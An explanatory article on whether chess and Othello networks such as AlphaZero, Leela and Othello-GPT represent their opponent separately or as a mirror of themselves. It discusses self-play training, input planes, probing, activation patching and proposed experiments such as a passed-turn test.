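# Do game-playing neural networks represent the opponent separately from themselves?

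## How do AlphaZero and Leela play, and how does the opponent enter their input?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in 2017. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine with the same basic design. Both combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, and both learned through self-play, which means playing against current or recent copies of themselves. Good chess still depends on what the other player will do. Does a network trained this way hold information about its opponent as a distinct player, or only its own evaluation with the sides exchanged?

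*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6 and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network picks the knight move without any search. It may work out Black's capture the same way it works out its own moves, or it may hold separate information about how Black chooses. It may also respond only to the pieces and the squares they can reach, without representing either player's choices.

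### Self-play and the two outputs

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives the expected result for the player whose turn it is. A value of +1 means a certain win, 0 a draw and −1 a certain loss.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started the network with random parameters and let it play 44 million games of chess. A search of 800 simulations chose every move, for White and for Black alike. After each game the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the loss

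l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v the network's predicted value, π the move probabilities from the search, and p those from the policy head. The last term only keeps the parameters θ small. The network thus learns to predict who will win and to imitate the search, and in the next games the search uses this improved network.

Both players in a training game use the same parameters. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, generated its games with the best version so far, which a new version replaced after winning 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped that contest and always plays with its latest parameters. OpenSpiel's *alpha zero*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, also describes two searches that play each other and share one model. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021)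 trained the system afresh to study it. To vary the games, they added random noise to the move probabilities and chose the first thirty moves of each game partly by chance. A training opponent may therefore play an odd move, but it has no lasting habits that distinguish it from the next opponent.

Two recent Leela networks did not play their own training games. The one that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from search results that an earlier Leela model had produced. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained the other on stored self-play games from a 2024 run. In those games, too, one network had played against itself.

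The policy head gives probabilities only for moves by the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero's has 4,672 entries, covering 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, and Leela Chess Zero's has 1,858. Leela's value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and another head estimates how many moves remain. None of these outputs predicts the opponent's next move, and AlphaZero's loss has no term that rewards predicting it correctly. If the network computes anything about the opponent's reply, training can have favoured this only indirectly, through better move probabilities or a better estimate of the result.

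### How the search handles the opponent's turn

In actual play the network serves a tree search. The search starts from the current position and runs many playouts. Each playout follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated, calls the network there, and passes the value back up to every position on the path. At each step down, the search takes the move with the highest score

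Q + c · P · √N(position) / (1 + N(move))

Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* defines Q as the average value of the positions searched so far after a move, P as the probability the policy head gives that move, N as a count of visits, and c as a constant that sets how widely the search explores. AlphaZero gives an unvisited move a Q of 0, the value of a draw.

In chess one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth +0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black. The network gives the value for the side to move, which changes every move, so the search has to flip the sign at each step up the tree. Pseudocode posted by davidADSP (2019) adds the value at positions where the same player is to move as in the evaluated position, and subtracts it at the others.

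In an invented position, White considers offering a knight, which Black can take or refuse. With Black to move, the policy head assigns a probability of 0.7 to taking it and 0.3 to refusing. In this example, c is 1.

| Playout | Moves followed | Side to move at the end | Network's value for that side | Value for White | Average for the knight offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offer | Black | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
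| 2 | offer, capture | White | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 3 | offer, refusal | White | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.03 |

In the second playout neither reply has any visits, so the search picks the capture, which has the higher probability. The resulting position is worth +0.40 to White, so the search records it as −0.40 for Black. Before the third playout the capture scores −0.40 + 0.7 × √2 / 2, or about 0.09, and the refusal scores 0 + 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The search now tries the refusal and finds it worth +0.50 to Black. In a fourth playout it would choose the refusal again, since the refusal scores about 0.76 and the capture about 0.21. As most later playouts go the same way, White's average for the knight offer falls towards −0.50, and the search tries other moves for White.

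In this example, Black's choices come entirely from White's network. The same policy head proposes Black's replies, and the same value head, with the sign changed, decides between them. Silver and colleagues describe each search as a series of simulated games of self-play. The whole system therefore treats the opponent as a copy of itself by construction, whatever the network alone may represent. This is true even against an unfamiliar opponent. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and lost none of them, although its search used AlphaZero's own network at Stockfish's turns in the tree. Strength against unfamiliar opponents is therefore poor evidence that the network models them. Finding out whether the network represents the opponent separately requires testing it without the search.

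### The input, plane by plane

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid with one number per square. Six planes mark the pieces of the side to move, one for each type of piece. A 1 on the pawn plane means that side has a pawn on that square. Six more planes do the same for the opponent's pieces. Two planes record whether the position has occurred before, since a third occurrence allows a draw. These 14 planes are repeated for each of the last eight positions, including the current one. The remaining seven planes appear only once.

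| Planes | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Own pieces, per position | 6 | 6 |
| Opponent's pieces, per position | 6 | 6 |
| Repetitions, per position | 2 | 1 |
| Positions included | 8 | 8 |
| Castling rights of both sides | 4 | 4 |
| Colour of the side to move | 1 | 1 |
| Move counters | 2 | 1 |
| Constant planes | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 119 | 112 |

The program also turns the board so that the side to move always plays up it. Suppose White opens by moving a pawn to e4. On Black's turn, the black pieces go into the planes for own pieces and White's pawn goes into an opponent plane. AlphaZero flips the board both vertically and horizontally, as McGrath and colleagues describe, so the pawn appears on d5. Leela flips it only vertically, which puts the pawn on e5. The code of lczerolens, a software library for examining Leela's networks, does this by reversing the rows. According to the Chessprogramming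 wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Leela's engine also stores boards outside the network as own pieces and opponent pieces, with a flag for whether the colours are reversed.

The difference in flipping matters when comparing a network's activity across the two sides. Any position with White to move has an equivalent with Black to move, made by swapping the colours of the pieces and mirroring the board from top to bottom. Leela's piece planes are identical for the two positions, and only the plane for the colour of the side to move differs. AlphaZero's piece planes are reversed from left to right in the second position, so a king that was on e1 appears on d1, and the network receives a different input for what is, in chess terms, the same situation.

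The input to both programs already includes the labels "mine" and "the opponent's", so finding these labels deeper in the network is not, by itself, evidence that it models the other player.

### What the position history can reveal

Eight successive positions contain seven moves, and the opponent always made the last one, so four of the seven are the opponent's. This history is the only part of the input that shows this particular opponent's moves. The current board is the result of both sides' earlier choices, but it does not show who made which choice or when.

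DeepMind originally included the history in AlphaGo Zero because of the rules of Go, not to model opponents. Go forbids certain repetitions, so the stones on the board aren't enough to determine which moves are legal, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. In chess, one position is enough to determine the state of the game when combined with the extra planes for castling and counters, but McGrath and colleagues report that the earlier positions still improve play marginally. Jenner and colleagues suggest that knowing the opponent's last move may make the current threats easier to find.

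A small test from the Leela users' forum fits this suggestion. Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, noticed that Leela, playing White, blundered its queen when given only the current position, but not when also given the preceding moves. Leela's policy head gave the refutation, a Black bishop move to b4, a probability of 19.3% with the history and 0.31% without it. Black's previous move had been a knight move that protected b4. When Cooke replaced it with a pawn move that also protected b4, the probabilities were 18.4% with the history and 0.74% without it. With a knight move that did not protect b4, the probability stayed near zero either way. Cooke concluded that the network uses the history to find squares that have recently gained support. Another forum member objected that Leela had always trained with the history, so it never learned to play without it. Even if Cooke is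 right, the history helped the network find a newly protected square, a tactical effect that would need no information about the Black player's habits.

A network can learn something about players from their past moves when the players differ. Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to predict people's moves in online games. In one of their smaller models, adding seven earlier positions raised the share of correct predictions from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly in games between weaker players, and going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. The history includes earlier moves by the player whose move the network is predicting, so the gain may not come from information about the opponent. In self-play, both sides share their parameters, so a network has much less to learn about the players from their past moves.

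For their experiments, Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela to play without any game history, and it lost no strength. The retrained network does not receive the opponent's past moves, so whatever it represents about Black's reply in the knight puzzle must come from the current position.

### Reading and changing what a network computes

A network transforms the input position into its output through a series of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers for a given position are called activations. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, 256 for every square of the board. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, with 768 activations for each square. Activations have no labels, so researchers need a method to connect them with facts about chess.

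A probe is a small model trained to read one chosen fact from a network's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To test whether a layer encodes that the side to move still has both its bishops, a researcher collects many positions with and without the pair, fits the weights on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with others trained on the raw input, because if a fact is equally easy to read from the input, the network's computation hasn't made it easier to read. They also trained probes on random numbers, to check that the method does not find structure everywhere. A successful probe shows that the information is available in a layer, but the network may not use it.

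Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular part of its activations. The researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in some detail, such as a single pawn that spoils the winning move. The researcher then reruns the original position, but replaces some activations, such as those for one square in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, the output depended on information at that place. If it hardly changes, the difference between the two positions did not matter there. The choice of altered position determines what the test can detect. Jenner and colleagues looked for changes that disrupted Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a much weaker network.

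Researchers can search for sparse features by starting from a network's activations, without first choosing a fact to look for as they do with probes and most patching experiments. They train a second network to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of directions, with a penalty that keeps most directions inactive for any one input. Each direction the second network uses is a sparse feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the positions where it is most active. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 of these features from a network that predicts human moves. Many responded to familiar tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and were most active on the squares involved. These labels are human interpretations of examples, and the most active positions alone may not show whether a feature that is active whenever the opponent threatens a fork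 represents the arrangement of the pieces or a move the opponent is likely to choose.

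## How could one tell a separate model of the opponent from the network's own evaluation reversed?

A feature that becomes active whenever Black threatens a fork fits three different accounts of what the network holds about Black.

According to the board-only account, the network represents the pieces and each side's possible moves, but not how the opponent chooses a move. In the knight puzzle, its activations would show that Black's pawn can capture on g6, but not that Black is going to play this move. They would show that the capture was possible just as clearly in a position where it was a mistake.

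On the mirror account, the network also predicts Black's choice of move, using the machinery it uses for its own moves with the roles exchanged. The reply it predicts should then be the one it would play in Black's place. If it tends to misjudge a certain type of attack when attacking, it should misjudge the opponent's attacks of that type in the same way.

On the separate-opponent account, the network has information about the other player's choices or traits that it could not get by swapping the roles. For example, it might predict a poor reply from a weak player even though it would choose a good reply itself in that player's place.

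Designers have built agents with both mirror and separate models of the opponent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) contrasts a system by He and colleagues, which has an additional network to represent how the opponent plays, with one by Raileanu and colleagues, which infers other agents' goals by using its own current way of playing. AlphaZero and Leela have no component built for either purpose, so anything they represent about the opponent was learned, and only tests on the trained network can show which pattern it follows.

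### Why the obvious tests fail

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the opponent's evaluation of the position, and the probe succeeds. In chess this reveals nothing about the opponent. If the network's value for the side to move in position s is v(s), the opponent's expected result is −v(s), because one player's gain is the other's loss. A linear probe for the network's own value has the form

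v(s) ≈ w · z(s) + b

where z(s) stands for the activations, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant. Reversing the signs of w and b turns it into a probe for the opponent's evaluation, with exactly the same accuracy. The same holds for Leela's three-part value head, since the opponent's chance of winning is the network's own chance of losing.

Many chess concepts have this defect too. The conventional engine Stockfish scores White's and Black's threats and subtracts one from the other, and McGrath and colleagues concentrated on such differences when they probed AlphaZero. Reversing the sign of a probe's output for "own threats minus opponent's threats" gives the opponent's version of that score, even if the network never represents the two sides' threats separately, so a useful test needs a score for each side.

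Swapping the colours, by recolouring the pieces and turning the board, also fails as a test, because the player to move keeps the same pieces and the same prospects. Both programs already turn every position towards the player to move, so Leela's input hardly changes, and all three accounts predict almost identical activations before and after the swap. AlphaZero's input comes out reversed from left to right, so comparing its activations mainly measures whether the network treats the two wings of the board alike.

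### Handing over the turn

A better comparison changes only whose turn it is. Let s be a position with White to move, and let s′ be the passed-turn position, with the same pieces on the same squares but Black to move. The network evaluates the two positions in separate runs, and v(s′) is its value for Black.

If the turn made no difference, v(s′) would equal −v(s). Usually it does make a difference, and having the move is worth

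v(s) + v(s′)

to White. In an invented example, v(s) = 0.30 and v(s′) = −0.10. With Black to move, the position is still worth 0.10 to White, so having the move is worth 0.20.

The test concerns the part of v(s′) that v(s) does not predict. From a large collection of positions, the researcher fits a curve f that predicts v(s′) from v(s) alone, and computes the remainder

r(s) = v(s′) − f(v(s))

The next step is to train a probe to read r(s) from z(s), the activations from the run with White to move. Suppose that having the move is worth 0.20 on average when v(s) is near 0.30, which makes the position above typical. (Having the move is worth less in a nearly decided game, so f should be a curve.) The table compares the position above with a second invented one.

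| Position | v(s) | v(s′) | Worth of the move | f(v(s)) | r(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

In position B, White is better only because it is White's turn and White can stop a strong threat. A probe that reads only the network's own evaluation, or that evaluation reversed, gives the same answer for A and B, so a probe that distinguishes them must be using information about what Black could do if it were Black's turn.

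Check and zugzwang need special handling. If White is in check, passing would let Black capture the king, which cannot happen in chess, so the researcher has to leave these positions out. In zugzwang, every move makes the player's position worse, so the player would rather pass, and v(s) + v(s′) is negative. These positions are legal and can stay in the sample, but they occur mostly in endgames with few pieces, so a probe could score well on them just by recognising an endgame. Many conventional chess programs save time by letting one side skip a turn during the search, and most of them turn this off for the same two exceptions, when a side is in check and when it has only its king and pawns left.

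A network that receives the position history is also harder to test. The moves that led to s do not lead to s′, so s′ needs a different history, and a change in the network's output could come from that history instead of the change of turn. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues retrained without history avoids this problem.

A successful probe would refute the idea that the network holds only its own evaluation with the sides exchanged. It would be weaker evidence against the board-only account, because a list of Black's possible captures already predicts part of r(s). It could not favour the separate-opponent account over the mirror account, because v(s′) is by definition the network's own evaluation in Black's place. As far as searches of the literature show, nobody has published this test for AlphaZero or Leela.

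### What a probe's score is worth

A probe that is flexible enough can learn a task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language network. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from ELMo's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same types of probe to predict those labels. Nothing in ELMo's training gave it information about the random labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels.

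| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the meaningless task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

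Random labels work as a control for words because the same words recur in the test sentences, but they do not carry over directly to chess, where most middlegame positions occur only once. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a substitute in studying an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They rearranged the cells of every board by one fixed random rule and trained control probes on the results. The scrambled boards hold the same information as the originals, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. In chess the same procedure would put pawns on the last rank and leave both kings in check, so a low control score might only reflect how strange the boards were.

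*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises the control-task method because random labels produce a relatively trivial task that does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly measure how much the probe did on its own.

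A control from *Excess Separability* (2026) looks more useful for the passed-turn test. That paper is about detecting whether a model has already seen the questions in a benchmark, but it also involves two sets of inputs that may differ in superficial ways. Besides random labels, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that a researcher can build from the surface differences alone. Positions with a large r(s) probably look different from others, with more exposed kings and undefended pieces. A probe on Leela's activations should therefore have to predict r(s) better than the best predictor built from counts of attacked pieces, open lines and possible captures. A positive result would then also be much harder to explain by the board-only account.

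A failed probe proves less than a successful one. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the researcher looked. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and Black is going to capture exactly when they are equal. No weighted sum of the two can separate the captures from the other cases, but their product can, since it is +1 when Black is going to capture and −1 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues describe another way a probe can miss a property. They used sparse probes, which give most activations a weight of zero. If the network marks a threat to the queen on the square where the queen stands, a sparse probe may learn only the most common squares and miss the same threat elsewhere.

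### Exchanging the roles inside the network

If the mirror account is right, the network should encode the opponent's side of the game in the same form as its own. Probes can test this by transfer. A researcher trains a probe on the threats of the side to move, and then tests it on the opponent's threats without retraining it. If it works as it stands, it has found a direction that measures threats regardless of whose they are. The mirror account predicts that it will work after a fixed linear exchange of roles, a matrix R that converts the code for the opponent into the code for oneself:

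opponent's threats ≈ w · R z(s) + b

R must also turn the board, since the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions. It has to be fitted to other facts, such as the positions of each side's pieces and the safety of each king. Fitting it to the threats themselves would always succeed, because some matrix converts any linear probe into any other. Stockfish's separate scores for White and Black can supply the labels, once they are sorted by whose turn it is.

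If a probe trained on one player's threats also worked on the other's, that would show a common format, which is compatible with the board-only account. Testing choices is more informative. The researcher trains the probe on the move the network is about to play and tests it, after the exchange, on the move the network would play in the opponent's place. Success would support the mirror account over the board-only account. If the probe transferred for threats but not for choices, that would favor the board-only account, though a separate code for the opponent's choices could produce the same result.

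An experiment on people shows that neural codes for self and other can share a format even when they vary along mostly different directions. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that keeps track of location, while 21 participants steered a figure on a screen to chase fleeing prey. The ten main directions of variation in the code for the participant's own position accounted for 70.7% of the variance in that code, but only 12.4% of the variance in the code for the chosen prey. Yet a simple linear transformation aligned the two codes, and a decoder for the participant's own position also worked for the prey they were chasing. Finding different directions for self and opponent in a chess network therefore would not count against the mirror account.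 The experiment tested only positions, and the prey fled by a fixed rule, so it offers no comparable result for choices.

Whether a network learns to treat equivalent situations alike seems to depend on its training. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical except for their outputs, to find a goal in a maze with six successive forks. One learned by DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the other by PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. After both had solved the maze, Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar each network's activations were for pairs of places in it.

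The DQN network had similar activations for places that the maze's symmetry makes equivalent, but not for places that merely called for the same action. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groups cannot explain the PPO result. A third method, SARSA, learns values as DQN does but gathers its experience as PPO does, and it produced the DQN pattern. This suggests that the difference comes from the training objective rather than the way of collecting data. In a pole-balancing task and Pong, mirrored situations again showed increased similarity only under DQN, though the effect in Pong was small.

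None of these agents learned through self-play, and AlphaZero fits neither description, since it learns both values and move probabilities. An exchange of roles might therefore hold for its values but not for its moves. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to check both. When separate networks chose actions and estimated values, the action network specialised in information relevant to actions, and the value network in values and in how the environment changes. In AlphaZero, however, both outputs depend on the same main layers.

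Halvagal and colleagues leave one test to future work that would suit chess well. It looks for a matrix W such that

z(g · s) ≈ W z(s)

where g is a symmetry of the task. In chess, the researcher could replace g · s with the passed-turn position s′. Passing is not a true symmetry, because it changes who is better off, so a good fit on new positions would be a strong result. It would mean that the activations with White to move already contain, in linear form, most of what the network computes when it is in Black's place.

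Similarity scores compare the two sides without any probe. The usual one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let each row of a table X hold the activations for one position, and let the same row of Y hold those for the position one move later, when the opponent has the turn. After subtracting each column's mean,

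CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that X and Y arrange the positions in the same pattern. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations, and for the present purpose this is a weakness. If the directions for "mine" and "yours" changed places whenever the turn changed, that would be a rotation, and the score would be the same as if they had stayed where they were.

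High scores can also arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected CKA of unrelated activations grows roughly as d/n, the number of activations divided by the number of examples. For one layer of AlphaZero, with 16,384 activations and 100,000 positions, that ratio is 0.16. Comparing all 20 layers with one another and reporting the best of the 400 scores raises the score expected by chance further. To correct for this, they shuffle the rows of one table many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, and count only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled results. Even a corrected score would do little to distinguish the three accounts, because two positions one move apart share almost the entire board, so all three predict that their activations will be related.

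### From readable to used

A network may hold information about the opponent that has no effect on its moves. Lovering and colleagues therefore added behavioural tests, using boards on which the agent wins only if it responds correctly to the pattern being tested. Researchers also commonly delete the direction that a probe has found and see whether the network plays worse.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that deleting a single direction does not remove the information a probe reads. In small networks trained on simple sequence tasks, a new probe recovered the old accuracy after the deletion, for example 0.987 before and 0.988 after. If a network stores the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. A drop in performance, or the lack of one, is then not evidence of whether the network needs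 the fact. Jiang instead removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in two larger pretrained networks, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. The procedure still leaves nonlinear copies in place.

In Leela, a researcher should delete only r(s), the remainder from the passed-turn test. Deleting the opponent's entire evaluation would also delete the network's own, and the network would then play badly whichever account is correct.

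Patching can test whether the network uses information about the opponent in the same format as information about its own side. In a hypothetical experiment, White is to move and a black rook attacks a white knight and a white bishop. A pawn defends the bishop, but Black should still prefer to take it, because recapturing would allow checkmate. The researcher takes the activations that carry Black's options, applies the exchange R, and substitutes the result for the activations that carry White's own options in a second position. There, a white rook attacks a black knight and a black bishop on the mirrored squares, and the policy head rates the two captures about equally. If the patch carries Black's choice, the probability of taking the bishop should rise, as the mirror account predicts. If it carries only the fact that the bishop is defended, the probability of taking the knight should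 rise instead.

A patch that had no effect, or an erratic one, would be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations directly may push a network so far outside the states that occur in play that its later layers no longer compute anything coherent. Changing one fact about the position instead can alter other facts too, because they depend on one another. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen away to remove the opponent's threat to capture it also exposes the king to check. Patches of the same size from unrelated positions would show how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone.

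### Two opponents, one board

In every test so far, the opponent has been the network itself. To support the idea that a network models its opponent separately, rather than reversing its own evaluation, a researcher needs to show that it responds differently to two different opponents when the board is the same. The network could detect the difference between them only from the position history.

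A researcher can construct two histories that end in the same position, only one of which shows Black giving away a knight. In the first, Black moves a knight to a square that White's queen attacks, and the queen takes it. In the second, the knight is missing from the start, and the queen moves to the same square without capturing anything. In both, a pawn move soon afterwards resets the counter for the fifty-move draw rule. The last few moves should also be identical, because Cooke's forum experiment suggests that Leela uses them to find newly protected squares.

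A difference in the activations would not be enough, since the inputs differ. What matters is the reply the network expects. Let q(m) be the probability of Black's reply m that a probe reads before White moves, and let p(m) be the probability that the policy head gives m once White has moved and it is Black's turn. The mirror account predicts that the careless history changes both by the same amount:

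q(m | careless) − q(m | careful) ≈ p(m | careless) − p(m | careful)

Suppose the probe's probability for a blunder rises from 5% to 30% after the careless history, while the policy head gives that blunder 2% in both cases. The network would then be predicting a mistake by Black that its own policy would rarely choose in Black's place, and applying that policy with the roles exchanged could not produce the prediction. If White's policy head began to favour a trap that only a careless player would fall into, the network would also be using the information about Black to choose its moves.

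This test needs a network that still receives the history. Jenner and colleagues' retrained version of Leela receives only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same version, because a single board makes it easier to prepare altered positions for patching. The original network receives the history, but a negative result there would be easy to explain, since self-play gave it little reason to learn that a player who has blundered once may blunder again.

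## Do networks label pieces by colour or by whose turn it is?

AlphaZero and Leela receive the pieces already sorted into the mover's own and the opponent's, so they cannot show whether a network would learn this distinction on its own. Othello-GPT, a small network of the type used for language models, is a better test. It learned to continue written records of Othello games, which contain neither a board nor a player's point of view. Researchers first tried to read each disc from the network's activations as black or white, with partial success. They did much better when they labelled discs "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it was.

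### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games in which both sides made random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5, C6, D6, and had to predict the next one. They didn't tell it the rules, the layout of the board or who made each move. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any game that began on C5, one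 of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

Predicting legal moves this well probably requires keeping track of the discs. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misread at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more they misread in an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, misread only 1.7% of squares in the network's seventh layer. The network seemed to store the board in a form that no weighted sum of activations could recover.

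### Changing the labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept Li and colleagues' network but changed the labels. On Black's turns they called black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on White's turns they did the reverse. With these labels, linear probes could classify the squares almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly. Row 0 is the input to the first layer, and the other rows are the activations after layers 1 to 7.

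| Layer | Colour labels, linear probe | Colour labels, nonlinear probe | Mine/yours labels, linear probe | Untrained network, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
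| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

Always guessing the most common colour for a square at that point in the game scores 61.8%. The untrained baseline is much lower than the 71 to 73% in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the new probes beat both by a wide margin.

The 90.9% in row 0 probably belongs in row 1, since at row 0 the network holds only the latest move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu repeated the comparison on their own network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) and found 90.8% after the first layer. Their figures for later layers also match the mine/yours column if that column is shifted down one row. With colour labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75.8%.

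Colour is hard to read because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. As with the two activations that jointly encoded Black's capture, a linear probe cannot read this product, but a nonlinear probe can. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes learned to do this. The linear colour probes presumably reach 75% because they can still detect empty squares.

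The rules of Othello favour the role-relative code because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" therefore needs to learn each pattern only once, instead of separately for Black and White. Nanda came across the code through a single neuron that was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when those colours were swapped. A probe trained only on one side's turns also worked reasonably well on the other side's once Nanda reversed its output. Disc ownership therefore passes a simple version of the transfer test for the mirror account.

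### Two discs over two turns

The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. (Letters count rows and numbers count columns.) Suppose Black opens on C5, which encloses the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies on C6 and turns it white, and Black plays on D6 and turns it black again.

| Latest move | Side to move | Colour of D4 | Label of D4 | Colour of D5 | Label of D5 |
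|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| White C6 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| Black D6 | White | black | yours | black | yours |

The label of the disc on D4 changes every turn, even though its colour never does. The disc on D5 changes colour every turn but is always "yours", because the player who has just captured it is the opponent of the player who moves next. After each move, all the mover's discs are "yours", including the new and captured ones, and the other side's remaining discs are "mine".

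The network therefore has to relabel the discs on the board after every move, except those just captured. Using a linear probe, Nanda and colleagues found that it also encodes which discs the latest move captured. When they subtracted the corresponding direction from the activations, the network predicted moves as if the capture had not happened, though this worked less reliably than their edits of the board labels.

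Attention heads carry information from earlier moves to the current one. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that draw only on moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that draw only on the opponent's. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two kinds. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that they carry each disc's colour forward from earlier turns. Labels from turns when the same player was to move can stay the same, but labels from the other player's turns have to be reversed. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares, and Maar calls it a rough approximation. If it is roughly right, the network has learned to swap the two players' roles, at least for the ownership of discs.

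### Changing a label changes the predicted moves

To find out whether the network uses these labels, Nanda and colleagues changed them directly. They took the direction p that a probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and added a multiple of it to the activations x in each layer:

x′ = x + αp

The number α sets the strength of the change. In the example above, White's legal moves after Black C5 are C4, C6 and E6. If the network treated the disc on D4 as "mine", its predictions should lose C4 and gain B6, D6 and F6.

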